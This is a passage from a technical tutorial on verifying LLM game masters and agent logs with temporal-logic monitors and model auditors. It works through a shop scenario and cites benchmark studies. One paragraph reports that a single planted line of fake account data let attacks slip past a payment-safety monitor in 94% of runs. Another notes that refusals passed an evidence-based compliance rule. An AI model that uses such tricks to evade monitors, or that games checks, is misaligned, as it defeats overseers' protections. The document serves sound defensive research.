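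Knowledge is the hardest family to use. Suppose the game master tells Ana that Ben is offering her "the watered oil", which he watered alone in the back room. If she then refuses to buy it, the formula in the table holds, because the fact was in her observation. The error was in sending it. Catching the leak takes a second formula,

$$\phi \in O_i(t) \Rightarrow \exists s \le t:\ \text{learn}(i,\phi,s)$$

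where $\text{learn}(i,\phi,s)$ means that on turn $s$ the player was in a position to see, hear or be told $\phi$. A breach of the formula in the table is also weaker evidence than a breach of the others. Ana may accuse Ben of watering the oil because her model guessed, or because shopkeepers in stories often do. An annotator should look at such cases before calling them errors.

These formulas can't detect when the game master ignored or undid a decision, because the attempted action and the event statement are both prose.

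### Temporal operators on a log that ends

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for conditions that span several steps. Its operators replace the explicit turn numbers above, and standard tools can turn many of its formulas into monitors. The checks here need seven operators. In the table, $n$ is the last turn of the log.

| Operator | Name | True at turn $t$ if |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{Y}\,\varphi$ | yesterday | $t > 1$ and $\varphi$ held at $t-1$ |
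| $\mathbf{O}\,\varphi$ | once | $\varphi$ held at some turn up to and including $t$ |
| $\mathbf{H}\,\varphi$ | historically | $\varphi$ held at every turn up to and including $t$ |
| $\varphi\ \mathbf{S}\ \psi$ | since | $\psi$ held at some turn $s \le t$, and $\varphi$ held at every turn after $s$ up to $t$ |
| $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ | next | $t < n$ and $\varphi$ holds at $t+1$ |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ holds at some turn from $t$ to $n$ |
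| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ holds at every turn from $t$ to $n$ |

As written, the ordering rule for the back door would allow the door to open all day after one unbolting in the morning, even if Ben had bolted it again. The "since" operator, $\mathbf{S}$, corrects this. The rule $\mathbf{G}(\text{open} \Rightarrow (\neg\text{bolt}\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{unbolt}))$ requires that whenever the door opens, somebody has unbolted it and nobody has bolted it since.

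Logicians first defined LTL for infinite executions, but a log is finite. LTL$_f$, the version for finite traces, uses the definitions in the table, where the trace ends at $n$. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal safety methods, adopts LTL$_f$ for agents' plans because plans are also finite sequences.

Finite-trace logic gives every formula a definite truth value, and that can be unfair to a player whose run ended early. The delivery property from the first section becomes

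$$\mathbf{G}(\text{accept} \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{deliver} \lor \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{deliver} \lor \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{deliver})$$

If the log stopped after turn 4, every "next" that referred to turn 5 or 6 would be false, so Ben would count as a cheat even though he still had two turns left.

The inconclusive verdict, here called "undecided", avoids this. A monitor returns "true" if every way of continuing the run would satisfy the formula, "false" if none would, and "undecided" otherwise. Even after Ben delivers on turn 5, the whole formula is undecided, because he could still sell something else and not deliver it. A formula that begins with "always" usually stays undecided until it fails or the run ends.

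A program that reports only failures can therefore mislead its users. Ferrando notes that when a monitor looks only for bad beginnings of a run, the lack of a report means that it has found none so far, not that the run satisfies the property. Once the simulation has finished and no deadline is pending, the researcher can switch to the finite-trace reading and record "true".

### A monitor for the lantern

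For the persistence rule, the monitor needs three yes-or-no inputs on each turn. *Got* means that an event gives Ana the lantern, *lost* that an event takes it from her, and *elsewhere* that the turn's record places the lantern somewhere other than with her. The invariant is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(\text{elsewhere} \land (\neg\text{lost}\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{got})\big)$$

In words, the lantern is never elsewhere while Ana has received it and not lost it since.

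A monitor doesn't have to reread the log to evaluate "since". Let $r_t$ be the truth value of $\neg\text{lost}\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{got}$ at turn $t$. Either Ana gets the lantern on this turn, or she had it already and does not lose it:

$$r_t = \text{got}_t \lor (\neg\text{lost}_t \land r_{t-1}), \qquad r_0 = \text{false}$$

One remembered bit is enough, however long the run. The whole monitor is a few lines of Python:

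```python
held = False
for turn in log:
    held = turn.got or (held and not turn.lost)
    if turn.elsewhere and held:
        print("Persistence broken on turn", turn.number)
```

On the lantern log it goes through these values.

| Turn | Got | Lost | Elsewhere | Held | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no | undecided |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | undecided |
| 3 | no | no | no | no | undecided |
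| 4 | no | no | no | no | undecided |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes | undecided |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | false |

On turn 1 the lantern is on Ben's shelf, but Ana hasn't received it yet, so there is no violation. On turn 5 Ana receives the lantern, which sets the bit that records the delivery. On turn 6 the lantern is back on the shelf in the narration while the bit is still set, so the monitor reports a violation.

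The formula is now permanently false, but the program may continue checking the log for other errors. It will raise an alarm on every later turn that mentions the lantern on the shelf. The researcher should group these alarms as one error, or a single early error in a long run will look like dozens. The researcher also needs to split any turn in which Ana takes the lantern and hands it back into two events. Otherwise, *got* and *lost* would both be true, and the monitor would record that she still has it.

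Other objects and holders need their own copies of the monitor. A first-order version of the logic handles this with quantifiers such as "for every object $o$ and every person $x$", and the program fills in the names it finds in the trace. If the game master calls the same object "the lantern" on turn 5 and "the lamp" on turn 6, the program will track two objects and miss any contradiction between the two turns.

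The lantern's location is not a grounded variable, so someone had to read the prose to decide that turn 5 was a delivery, a step the table does not show. A person or a model has to extract such facts from the narration unless the designer makes them grounded variables.

### Temporal logic on agents' logs

Researchers have recently tried these methods on real logs, mostly from agents that call tools. Each tool call is already a structured record with a name and arguments, so these logs are easier to check than a game master's prose.

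Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built a language for rules about procedure. A trace is a list of calls, each with the tool's name, its arguments, the result and its position. A typical rule is $\mathbf{G}(\text{search} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{cite})$, meaning that the agent must follow every search with a citation at some point. Rules may also range over things in the trace, such as every file the agent opened. Each rule $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the compliance score of a trace is

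$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $V$ is the set of broken rules.

The experiment covered seven models on twelve kinds of task, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Without intervention, mean compliance ranged from 0.596 to 0.909, and every model did worst on the overall order of its calls. Correct answers did not guarantee a correct procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but scored only 0.735 for compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 and was right in 43%. In a simulation, the final state of the shop can likewise look sensible after an impossible sequence of events.

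AgentLTL can also check a trace while it is still growing. A rule that something must eventually happen cannot be broken until the trace ends, so the program leaves those rules for later and enforces the rest. Blocking a call that broke a rule once, with a warning, raised compliance for five of the seven models. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also enforces temporal rules to prevent errors. Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a training reward for a small model, which gained 38 percentage points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance on task patterns it had not trained on.

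A weighted score suits training, where partial credit is useful, but it summarizes a game master's reliability poorly. If a shop has 50 equally weighted invariants and only persistence fails, the score is 0.98, yet that one failure may make Ben appear to have cheated. AgentLTL also reports the result for each rule. A simulation study should do the same and list the turn at which each failure occurred.

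TemporalGuard applies temporal logic to conversations, which are closer to a game master's output. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on verifying agents' plans, describes it as a past-time logic that enforces constraints on a conversation up to the moment of the check. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, lists a framework for such temporal guardrails by Cohen and colleagues. Past-time rules are useful because each turn can be checked using only the conversation so far, so a monitor never has to wait for later turns. The lantern monitor works in the same way. But logic alone cannot determine whether a sentence such as "Ben parts with it at last" counts as a delivery, so any monitor for prose also depends on whatever makes that decision.

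The most instructive results for a simulation designer come from the offline study by Kekatos and colleagues. They took public collections of recorded agent runs, some of which contained attacks, converted the tool calls into events and fed them to MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic. Their five general rules all had the same form,

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall a\,(\text{risky}(a) \Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}(a))$$

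with a different kind of risky action in each, such as deleting something or moving money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one collection and 71.8% of the attack sequences in another. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, 36 out of 123.

The collection with the harmless runs contained 6,899 runs, none with a recorded approval. The "once approved" part of the formula was therefore always false, and the rule reduced to "flag every risky action". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts. None of the three attack collections had real timestamps or structured state, so rules about elapsed time or state changes could not be tested on them.

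They then varied how much of the record the monitor could use, on runs that involved bank payments.

| What the monitor could use | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the recipient, compared with earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also approvals | No verdict possible: none in 1,545 runs | No verdict possible |
| Also times and state | No verdict possible: no timestamps | No verdict possible |

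Knowing the recipient removed nearly half of the false alarms but also reduced detection. The false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 25 harmless runs. On a larger pool of 700 harmless runs, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it fires only where the broader rule already did.

Four monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 of 483 attack sequences. A better monitor would not have caught the other 136, because the log lacked the information needed to detect them.

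Adding a field is not always enough. In the collection without approvals, each run had only one user message, at the start, so the user had no chance to approve anything. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined a collection in which agents had to ask before making changes, and found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. Simulations can have the same problem. If the game master sends every observation to every player, a check for players acting on unobserved facts will almost never find a violation, even if the log has a separate field for each player's observations.

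The study also shows why the source of a fact matters. The recipient rule accepted anyone who appeared in what looked like earlier account data, and a single planted line in that format defeated it in 94% of the payment runs it would otherwise have flagged. When the rule accepted only data returned by a lookup the agent had made, the tested trick stopped working. The two versions gave identical results on unaltered logs, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. In the shop, a poorly written program might record Ana's claim "I already have the lantern" as a change of holder. The program should update the holder only from event statements and keep what characters say in a separate field.

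### When a clean verdict is wrong

A monitor checks only the rules somebody wrote. In the offline study, 136 of the 483 attack sequences ended in an action that fell outside all five rules. A list of invariants for Ben's shop will have similar gaps. If it has no rule about the lantern's colour, the lantern can change from green to red without raising an alarm.

Rules can also be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues recognised actions and approvals by searching tool names for fragments of words. The fragment "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and the rules counted some tools that only read data as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. Such mistakes are more likely with a game master's prose, because its wording is less regular than tool names.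 A program that searches for "hands" to find deliveries will wrongly count "Ben warms his hands by the stove" as one.

A run can pass a rule because the rule never applied. Elkoussy and Perez used a rule that every name or number in an agent's answer must appear in the results of its tool calls. A refusal passes because it contains no names or numbers. When they told models to answer only from evidence, more answers passed, but for the two larger models most of the extra passes were refusals. Similarly, a run in which Ben never sells anything satisfies the delivery property. Researchers should report how often the "if" part of each rule was true. They can also test a monitor on a log with a known error, for example by deleting the delivery on turn 5 from a copy of the log and checking that the delivery monitor reports a violation.

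A more serious failure occurs when the stored state is right but the prose is wrong. Suppose the designer has grounded the lantern's location. The variable reads "Ana" after turn 5 and doesn't change on turn 6, because nothing moves the lantern. Uniqueness and persistence both hold. But on turn 6 the game master writes that the lantern is on Ben's shelf, and Ana receives that sentence. She accuses Ben on turn 7, and the invariant report for the run lists no violations.

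Grounding a variable thus protects its stored value, but the players respond to the narration. The stored value can also be wrong when the narration is right. For example, the game master might write that Ben takes 5 coins while the program moves 6, and a conservation check on the balances would still pass. A complete check must compare the attempted action, the event statement, the observations and the stored state with one another. Monitors can do this well for values that the game master writes into fixed fields, but for free prose they depend on how well facts are extracted from the text.

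### Writing rules by hand or inferring them

Writing invariants by hand takes time, and the designer will forget some. A program can instead look for conditions that held throughout a collection of runs that people have checked and found free of errors. It might find that balances never went below zero and that nobody opened the back door after the closing bell.

AgentLTL's benchmark comes close to this. For each task, a program carried out the procedure correctly, and Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules from that one trace. This method worked because each task had a procedure fixed in advance. They note that in real deployments experts would have to write the rules. A simulation with players who choose their own actions has no single correct trace, and if events occur in the same order in every checked run, that may reflect only the players' habits rather than a rule.

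Invariants inferred from a small sample of runs are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a legitimate but unusual event, such as Ana selling something to Ben, occurs in 5% of runs. The chance that 20 checked runs contain no example is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The program would then infer that Ana's balance never rises, and would report an error the first time she made a sale. It takes about 60 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and other kinds of unusual event could still be missing from those runs.

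Inferred rules can also reproduce the game master's mistakes. If the game master consistently fails to deduct the rent and the annotators miss the error, the program will infer that the till never changes overnight and will flag any run that deducts the rent correctly.

A worse problem for a study of conduct is that the program may infer a rule of the world from a player's repeated choice. If Ben delivers the lantern in every checked run, the program may infer that payment always leads to delivery. When Ben finally cheats, the monitor will report a game-master error, and the researcher may discard the run that the study was meant to find. A person therefore has to go through the inferred rules and remove any that a player could break by choice. Hand-written rules can contain the same mistake, but their designer has at least had to decide whether each rule describes the world or the players.

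In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled prompt a language model to translate rules from ordinary language into past-time LTL and then to build the monitor. Some of the prompts have the model check its own work. The translation still needs human review. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. LTL is a different language, and one-line rules about lanterns are probably easier to translate, but a mistranslated rule can run for the whole experiment without raising an error.

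For most simulations, it makes sense to write the rules on range, conservation, uniqueness and persistence by hand, because they are short, follow directly from the scenario, and apply to any object or quantity the designer chooses to ground. Inference is more useful for finding candidates for the other rules. For example, if it produces a rule that the back door never opens after the closing bell, the designer may realise that the scenario should have included that rule.

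## Finding contradictions in narration with a fact ledger and a model auditor

The lantern monitor worked because somebody had already read the prose and recorded where the lantern was on each turn. Doing that by hand for several hundred runs would be tedious, so researchers use language models instead. One model call maintains a fact ledger, a running list of what the narration has established. An auditor, a language model prompted to look for contradictions, compares each new event statement with that list.

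Ma and colleagues, whose cases from *Alien* and *From Russia with Love* appeared earlier, built such a system for their benchmark, NCP-Bench (NCP stands for "narrative commitment preservation"). Their ledger is a list of short facts in ordinary English, each with a permanent number. It includes lasting facts, such as where people are, what they own and what they know, but leaves out passing gestures. It also lists things that have not happened yet, for example that the player does not know who the villain is, because a later check may depend on them. When a fact stops being true, the program marks it as negated and stops using it for checks, but keeps it on file so a person can trace how the world changed.

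### Turn 6, step by step

Here is a ledger for Ben's shop after turn 5.

| No. | Fact | Established | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | The lantern is on Ben's shelf | Turn 1 | Negated on turn 5 |
| F2 | Ana and Ben have agreed on 6 coins for the lantern | Turn 2 | Active |
| F3 | Ben has put Ana's 6 coins in his till | Turn 3 | Active |
| F4 | Ben has told Ana that the lantern is full | Turn 5 | Active |
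| F5 | Ana has the lantern | Turn 5 | Active |

F4 records only what Ben said about how much oil there is. Ma and colleagues' prompt instructs the model not to record a character's statement as a fact about the world, or an action as finished when it has only begun.

On turn 6 Ana looks around the shop, and the game master writes that the till is shut and the lantern is on Ben's shelf. The audit has four steps.

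1. Extract. A model call reads the ledger and the event statement and proposes changes. It proposes adding "the till is shut" and "the lantern is on Ben's shelf", and negating F5.
2. Compare. The auditor receives the ledger, the earlier narration, Ana's attempted action, the new event statement and the proposed changes. It reports a conflict with F5, because Ana had the lantern and nothing on turn 6 moves it. It also checks that the event statement responds to what Ana attempted, which it does.
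3. Confirm. Another call receives the same material along with the auditor's report, and has to judge the conflict afresh. It finds no sentence in which Ana puts the lantern back and no sign of another lantern, so it upholds the conflict.
4. Commit. If no conflict had survived, the program would now write the proposed changes into the ledger. Since one has, the program leaves F5 active and logs a game-master error on turn 6.

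The program must not commit a proposal before the auditor checks it. The proposal to negate F5 has the same form as the legitimate negation of F1 on turn 5, when Ben handed the lantern over. If the program had committed it first, the ledger would have listed the lantern as on the shelf, and the auditor would have found no contradiction.

NCP-Bench ends a run at its first confirmed conflict, but a study's log usually continues, with players acting on the false sentence. The researcher therefore needs a rule for updating the ledger after a conflict. One workable rule is to keep F5, store the shelf sentence as a disputed entry, and link any later conflict about the lantern to the error on turn 6. The program should reject only the conflicting changes. It should still record "the till is shut", because that fact conflicts with nothing and a later check on the till may need it.

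The procedure takes two model calls per turn, plus one for each suspected conflict. A study with 200 runs of 30 turns would need 12,000 calls, not counting those for suspected conflicts.

### NCP-Bench

Ma and colleagues made 100 environments from film synopses, each played from the point of view of one character. An average environment starts with about 17 facts, 15 ordered plot steps and 12 commitments, or rules the narrator must keep. An invariant commitment, such as the player staying undercover until exposed, must hold during a stated part of the story. An ordering commitment requires one event to come before another, such as an alliance before a betrayal. An achievement commitment is a goal, such as obtaining the evidence.

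These commitments make the narrator responsible for the plot, so some of them concern things a player might choose to do. A study of conduct shouldn't include commitments of that kind, because a game master that had to keep a player undercover would have to block that player from confessing.

A language model plays a deliberately difficult player. It accuses people without evidence, tries to skip ahead and tests the limits of the world. It sees only what its character could see. A run ends when the auditor confirms a conflict, when the story has met every achievement commitment, or after 100 turns. The narration can conflict with a fact in the ledger, a commitment, or the player's input. It conflicts with the player's input when the narrator ignores or replaces what the player attempted. The main experiment tested six narrators, with Gemini-2.5-Flash as both player and auditor.

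| Narrator | Average turns | Runs with a fact conflict | Fact conflicts per 100 turns | Runs with a commitment conflict | Runs with a player-input conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.92 | 40% | 1.2 | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.80 | 64% | 2.6 | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.76 | 68% | 4.1 | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.88 | 55% | 3.5 | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.87 | 65% | 8.3 | 47% | 12% |
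| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.88 | 66% | 22.9 | 54% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its runs were still free of conflicts after 20 turns. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached turn 100 without a conflict.

Ma and colleagues emphasise the share of runs with a fact conflict, which ranges from 40% to 68%. That share is a poor measure of how often a narrator makes errors, because a run stops at its first confirmed conflict. Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4o-mini have almost the same share, although Kimi-K2.5 typically failed within three turns and GPT-4o-mini lasted about 25. The "per 100 turns" column corrects for this by dividing the number of runs with a fact conflict by the total turns played. On that measure, the highest narrator's rate is almost 20 times the lowest.

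The narrators made these errors even though the active facts were in their prompts, so a failed memory lookup can't explain them, though it may explain why the lantern returned to Ben's shelf. Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini barely changed its share of fact conflicts (59% versus 60%).

The player-input figures need more caution, because the prompt told the narrator to put advancing the plot first, above carrying out what the player attempted. GPT-5.2's 31% may partly result from following that instruction. In a study of conduct, the game master should have the opposite priority.

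Most simulated players aren't trying to break the story, so the comparison with a cooperative player is more relevant to ordinary studies. Ma and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini as narrator and GPT-5.4-mini as auditor. Runs averaged 46.08 turns with the cooperative player and 22.16 with the difficult one, and 19 runs instead of 3 reached the 100-turn limit. Fact conflicts were less frequent with the cooperative player, at 1.2 per 100 turns against 2.7, but because the runs were longer, the share containing a conflict was similar (56% against 60%). Even the lower rate is high for a study. If it were constant, about 31% of 30-turn runs would contain a fact conflict, though many of those conflicts would have no bearing on the property being studied.

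One author also narrated the *Iron Man* environment by hand. In one session, the author handled all 19 of the difficult player's moves and finished the story without a conflict. In another, the author lasted all 100 turns. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns in that environment, and the other five models lasted at most four. These sessions cover only one film, but they show that the task is possible.

All six narrators are older than the leading models of October 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. The closest evidence on newer models comes from story writing, where there is no player. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words from an outline and a running summary. A judge model counted between 6.7 and 11.8 contradictions per 10,000 words. People did not confirm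 these contradictions, and the counts include shifts of tone and style that wouldn't matter in a simulation. Still, the results suggest that models newer than those in NCP-Bench have the same problem.

### Could the expert review have found missed conflicts?

These results depend on the auditor, so Ma and colleagues tried three different ones on GPT-4o-mini's narration.

| Auditor | Runs with a fact conflict | Runs with a commitment conflict | Runs with a player-input conflict | Runs with no conflict |
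|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60 | 26 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64 | 32 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67 | 41 | 15 | 0 |

The auditors' totals for fact conflicts are close, which is reassuring for a ranking of narrators, but the auditors may not have found the same errors. Two auditors that flag 60 and 67 runs out of 100 could have as few as 27 flagged runs in common. The auditor also affects the story, because it determines when a run ends and what goes into the ledger given to the narrator. A stricter comparison would have all three auditors mark every turn of the same finished transcripts, then count the turns on which they agree.

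The expert review provides more evidence about false alarms. The experts disputed 4 of 100 outcomes, all because they thought a reported fact conflict was not real. The auditors reported fact conflicts in 60 to 67 of the runs, depending on the auditor, so about 6 or 7% of those verdicts were doubtful. Across the more than 2,200 turns in the runs, that is less than one false alarm per 500 turns, which is very good.

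The expert review could reveal very little about conflicts the auditor missed. If a run ended on turn 25, the auditor had found no conflict in the first 24 turns, but an expert checking the outcome would check only turn 25. In the few runs that ended without a conflict, an expert would have had to reread as many as 100 turns to dispute the outcome. People are also bad at finding such conflicts, as the two novelists in Li and colleagues' test showed.

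Wan and Chen accidentally showed that checking only a judge's alarms can miss a faulty prompt. Their prompt told the judge to report contradictions only after a marker in the story. They ran it on 20 short stories, once without any marker, so the instruction made no sense, and once with every chapter marked. When they checked all the alarms by hand, about the same share were correct in both versions. But of all the genuine errors that either version found, the judge caught about 38% with the faulty prompt and about 91% with the corrected one.

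Missed conflicts also make a narrator look better, because its runs last longer. Measuring them requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers usually plant contradictions at known turns in transcripts that people have checked carefully, then count how many the auditor catches.

### How accurately models detect contradictions

Tests with planted or annotated contradictions have produced very different results, depending on the model and the text.

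Ahuja and colleagues gave models short stories, half of them with a planted continuity error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 76% of the stories correctly, the same share as the English students. GPT-4o judged 64% correctly, and several open models did little better than guessing. In stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model, o1, was right 61% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%. Giving o1 more time to reason did not help. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current auditors, but later work has also found that accuracy drops with length.

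Li and colleagues' automated checker, which uses o4-mini, found 55% of the errors they had planted in stories. It found 62.5% of the factual errors but only 35% of the errors in narrative style. Of its 622 reports, 88% matched a planted error. Its true precision may be higher, because some of the other 72 reports may identify errors that the language model made when it wrote the stories.

The same model, o4-mini, did far better on a simpler task. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models lists of statements about where places lay on an invented map, and the statements in each list couldn't all be true. Across 380 lists, o4-mini recognised the contradiction 98.95% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and GPT-4o only 15%, so the choice of auditor matters a lot. The gap between o4-mini's 99% on short lists and its 55% on stories also suggests that it can recognise a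 contradiction once the relevant facts are side by side, and that finding them in pages of prose is harder. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to use a ledger.

Model auditors also raise false alarms. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) used ContraDoc, a collection of documents in which people had annotated self-contradictions. In one setting, GPT-4o flagged 79% of the documents that contradicted themselves and 30% of those that didn't. At those rates, a log with 100 turns and two errors would produce about 29 false alarms and fewer than two correct ones. A single event statement should be easier to judge than a whole document, but errors are rare in most logs, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

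This is why the procedure has a confirmation step. Let $s_1$ be the probability that the first check flags a turn with a real conflict, and $s_2$ the probability that the confirmation call upholds it. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the same probabilities for a turn without a conflict. For the two steps together,

$$s = s_1 s_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

If $s_1 = 0.79$ and $f_1 = 0.30$, and the confirmation call upholds 90% of the real conflicts and 10% of the false ones, then $s$ is 0.71 and $f$ is 0.03. The 29 false alarms drop to three, but a few more conflicts are missed. Confirmation can never raise $s$ above $s_1$, because the second call checks only what the first has flagged. Researchers have to measure $f_2$ on turns that the first check wrongly flagged, because measuring it on ordinary turns would make the confirmation call look better than it is.

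Ahuja and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check its own reports of plot holes, and their results suggest that the benefit depends on the text. On the short stories, accuracy fell from 76% to 74%. On the longer ones, it rose from 56% to 60%, and a stricter score, which also requires the model to point to the right sentences, rose from 0.35 to 0.50.

### Where the auditor goes wrong

#### A wrong entry

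An auditor that compares narration with a ledger can miss real errors and report false ones when the ledger is wrong. In another version of the lantern log, the game master describes the delivery on turn 5 as "Ben parts with it at last". The extraction call doesn't recognise this as a transfer, so the ledger still places the lantern on Ben's shelf. On turn 6 the game master wrongly writes that the lantern is on the shelf, and the auditor finds no conflict. If the game master then writes, correctly, that Ana carries the lantern out of the shop, the auditor reports an error.

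In the extraction call, Ma and colleagues tell the model to leave the ledger unchanged when it is uncertain. That guards against invented facts but makes omissions like this one more likely. Storing the source sentence and turn number with every entry lets the confirmation call check the original wording. A researcher can also have a different model build its own ledger from the same log, then check the entries that differ.

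A researcher can measure how much damage wrong entries do by introducing them deliberately. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) does this for document checking, where models use a record to judge whether the clauses cited in a text are still in force. It removes 25% or 50% of the record's links, or adds 10% false ones, and compares the models with a simple program that looks up the answer in the same damaged record. The equivalent for Ben's shop would be to delete a quarter of the ledger and count how many planted contradictions the auditor still catches. If it catches no more than a lookup program would, it isn't using the narration.

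#### Beliefs recorded as facts

Narration can be true and still reveal something a character shouldn't know. In one of Ma and colleagues' published examples, set in the *Toy Story* environment, Woody has not yet met Buzz Lightyear, and the narrator writes that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear." The sentence is true and doesn't tell Woody that anyone has arrived, but it gives the player a name that Woody shouldn't know, so Ma and colleagues count it as premature disclosure.

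In the shop, the game master might write that Ana is certain Ben kept the lantern. An extraction call could easily turn this into "Ben has the lantern" and negate F5. The ledger would then contain evidence of a fraud that never happened. The prompt's rule against treating dialogue as fact doesn't quite cover this sentence, because it is narration. The ledger should therefore have separate fields for what is true in the world, what each player has observed, and what each player believes or has claimed. A study of misconduct needs the last field anyway, since a lie is a claim that differs from what the speaker has observed.

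#### Long logs

An auditor that reads a whole log at once will report a smaller share of the log's errors as the log gets longer. Wan and Chen gave a judge complete stories by an earlier version of their writing system. The judge reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. Reported contradictions per 10,000 words therefore fell by about half between the shortest and longest stories, which Wan and Chen attribute to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in such a long text.

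To fix this, they had the judge look for errors in a fixed window of about the last 10,000 words, while using everything before it as evidence. They also tested the judge by planting contradictions in stories, and found that its recall did not drop as the text grew to 100,000 words. That result covers only contradictions that the text states outright. Forgotten state, such as the rain-soaked firewood that catches fire, is probably harder to detect.

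The ledger procedure narrows the check further, to one turn at a time. The auditor doesn't have to read a long transcript, but it relies on ledger entries that may be hundreds of turns old. For long runs, it is worth also running a windowed check against the full text, which can catch contradictions of facts that were never recorded in the ledger.

Researchers who can record the game master's next-word probabilities could also use entropy to help decide which turns deserve an extra audit. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the possible next words. In two Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that passages containing errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, which is too weak a signal to identify an error.

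#### Errors shared with the game master

If the same language model serves as both game master and auditor, it may make the same mistake in both roles. A model that interprets "Ben parts with it at last" as a remark about Ben's mood will narrate the lantern as still on the shelf, then report no contradiction when it audits. A confirmation call to that model won't help either, because $f_2$ in the formula above will be close to 1 for exactly those harmless sentences that the model tends to misread.

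Agreement between the calls is then weak evidence, however many calls there are. Ma and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem because none of their narrators was a Gemini model. Wan and Chen's judge came from the same family as one of their two writers. They acknowledge that it may have favoured that writer's stories, which is partly why they also tested a writer from another company.

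Using an auditor from a different model family is sensible and takes little effort, but models from different families are trained on much of the same text and can still share tendencies. The planted errors should therefore include some that the game master has made. A researcher can take these from the errors people find when checking a sample of runs by hand, and count how many the auditor missed.

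### Errors that recur across runs

An auditor that reads one log at a time can't tell whether a contradiction is isolated or recurs under the same conditions. If the lantern returns to the shelf in one run out of 200, the error adds a little noise to the violation rate. If the lantern returns whenever a buyer looks around before leaving, the error biases the rate, and the scenario needs to be fixed.

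*Automatic Bug Detection in LLM-Powered Text-Based Games Using LLMs* (Jin, Rao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of a text game, shows how to find such patterns. It used logs from 28 people who had played *DejaBoom!*, a mystery in which GPT-4 wrote all the text. The player has to find a bomb and a disposal kit within 30 steps, or the bomb explodes and the day starts again. The players took different routes and used different words, so their logs couldn't be compared line by line.

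Jin and colleagues first drew a graph of the game as its designers had intended it, with 20 scenes and arrows showing which had to come before which. GPT-4 then read each log two steps at a time, matched every step to a scene and summarised in a sentence what the player tried and what happened. This let the researchers calculate the share of players who completed each scene. They flagged a scene if fewer than 20% completed it, or if its completion rate was less than half that of the scene before. Seven scenes met these criteria, and GPT-4 grouped the summaries from each to show what had gone wrong.

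Only 17.2% of players got the disposal kit from a character called Merlin. The groups showed that he kept demanding false leads the designers had planted, such as evidence against another character. In another scene, characters leaked the Mad Hatter's location to players, though they weren't supposed to know it. The narration then disagreed with the stored state, because the game did not unlock him when the information came from the wrong person.

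Players reported seven bugs in a survey after the game. Five were in the flagged scenes, and Jin and colleagues found the other two by grouping the summaries from more scenes. The survey is an incomplete standard because players can report only what they noticed, and the study gives no false-alarm rate.

Much of the method's success depended on the graph. When Jin and colleagues removed it but kept the structured summaries, GPT-4 invented 400 labels of its own for the parts of the game. When they removed the summaries too, it invented 661. Many labels were different names for the same thing, so nobody could count how often a problem recurred.

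A researcher can do the same with Ben's shop by matching each run to a short list of scenes, such as offer, payment, delivery and departure, and counting the auditor's confirmed errors in each scene. Completion rates are less useful here than in *DejaBoom!* because, if few sellers complete the delivery scene, the game master may be losing track of lanterns or the sellers may be cheating, which is the behavior the study is trying to measure. The researcher should read runs with low completion rates closely, but label an error only after comparing what the seller attempted with what the game master wrote.

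## Testing a game master in worlds whose rules are known

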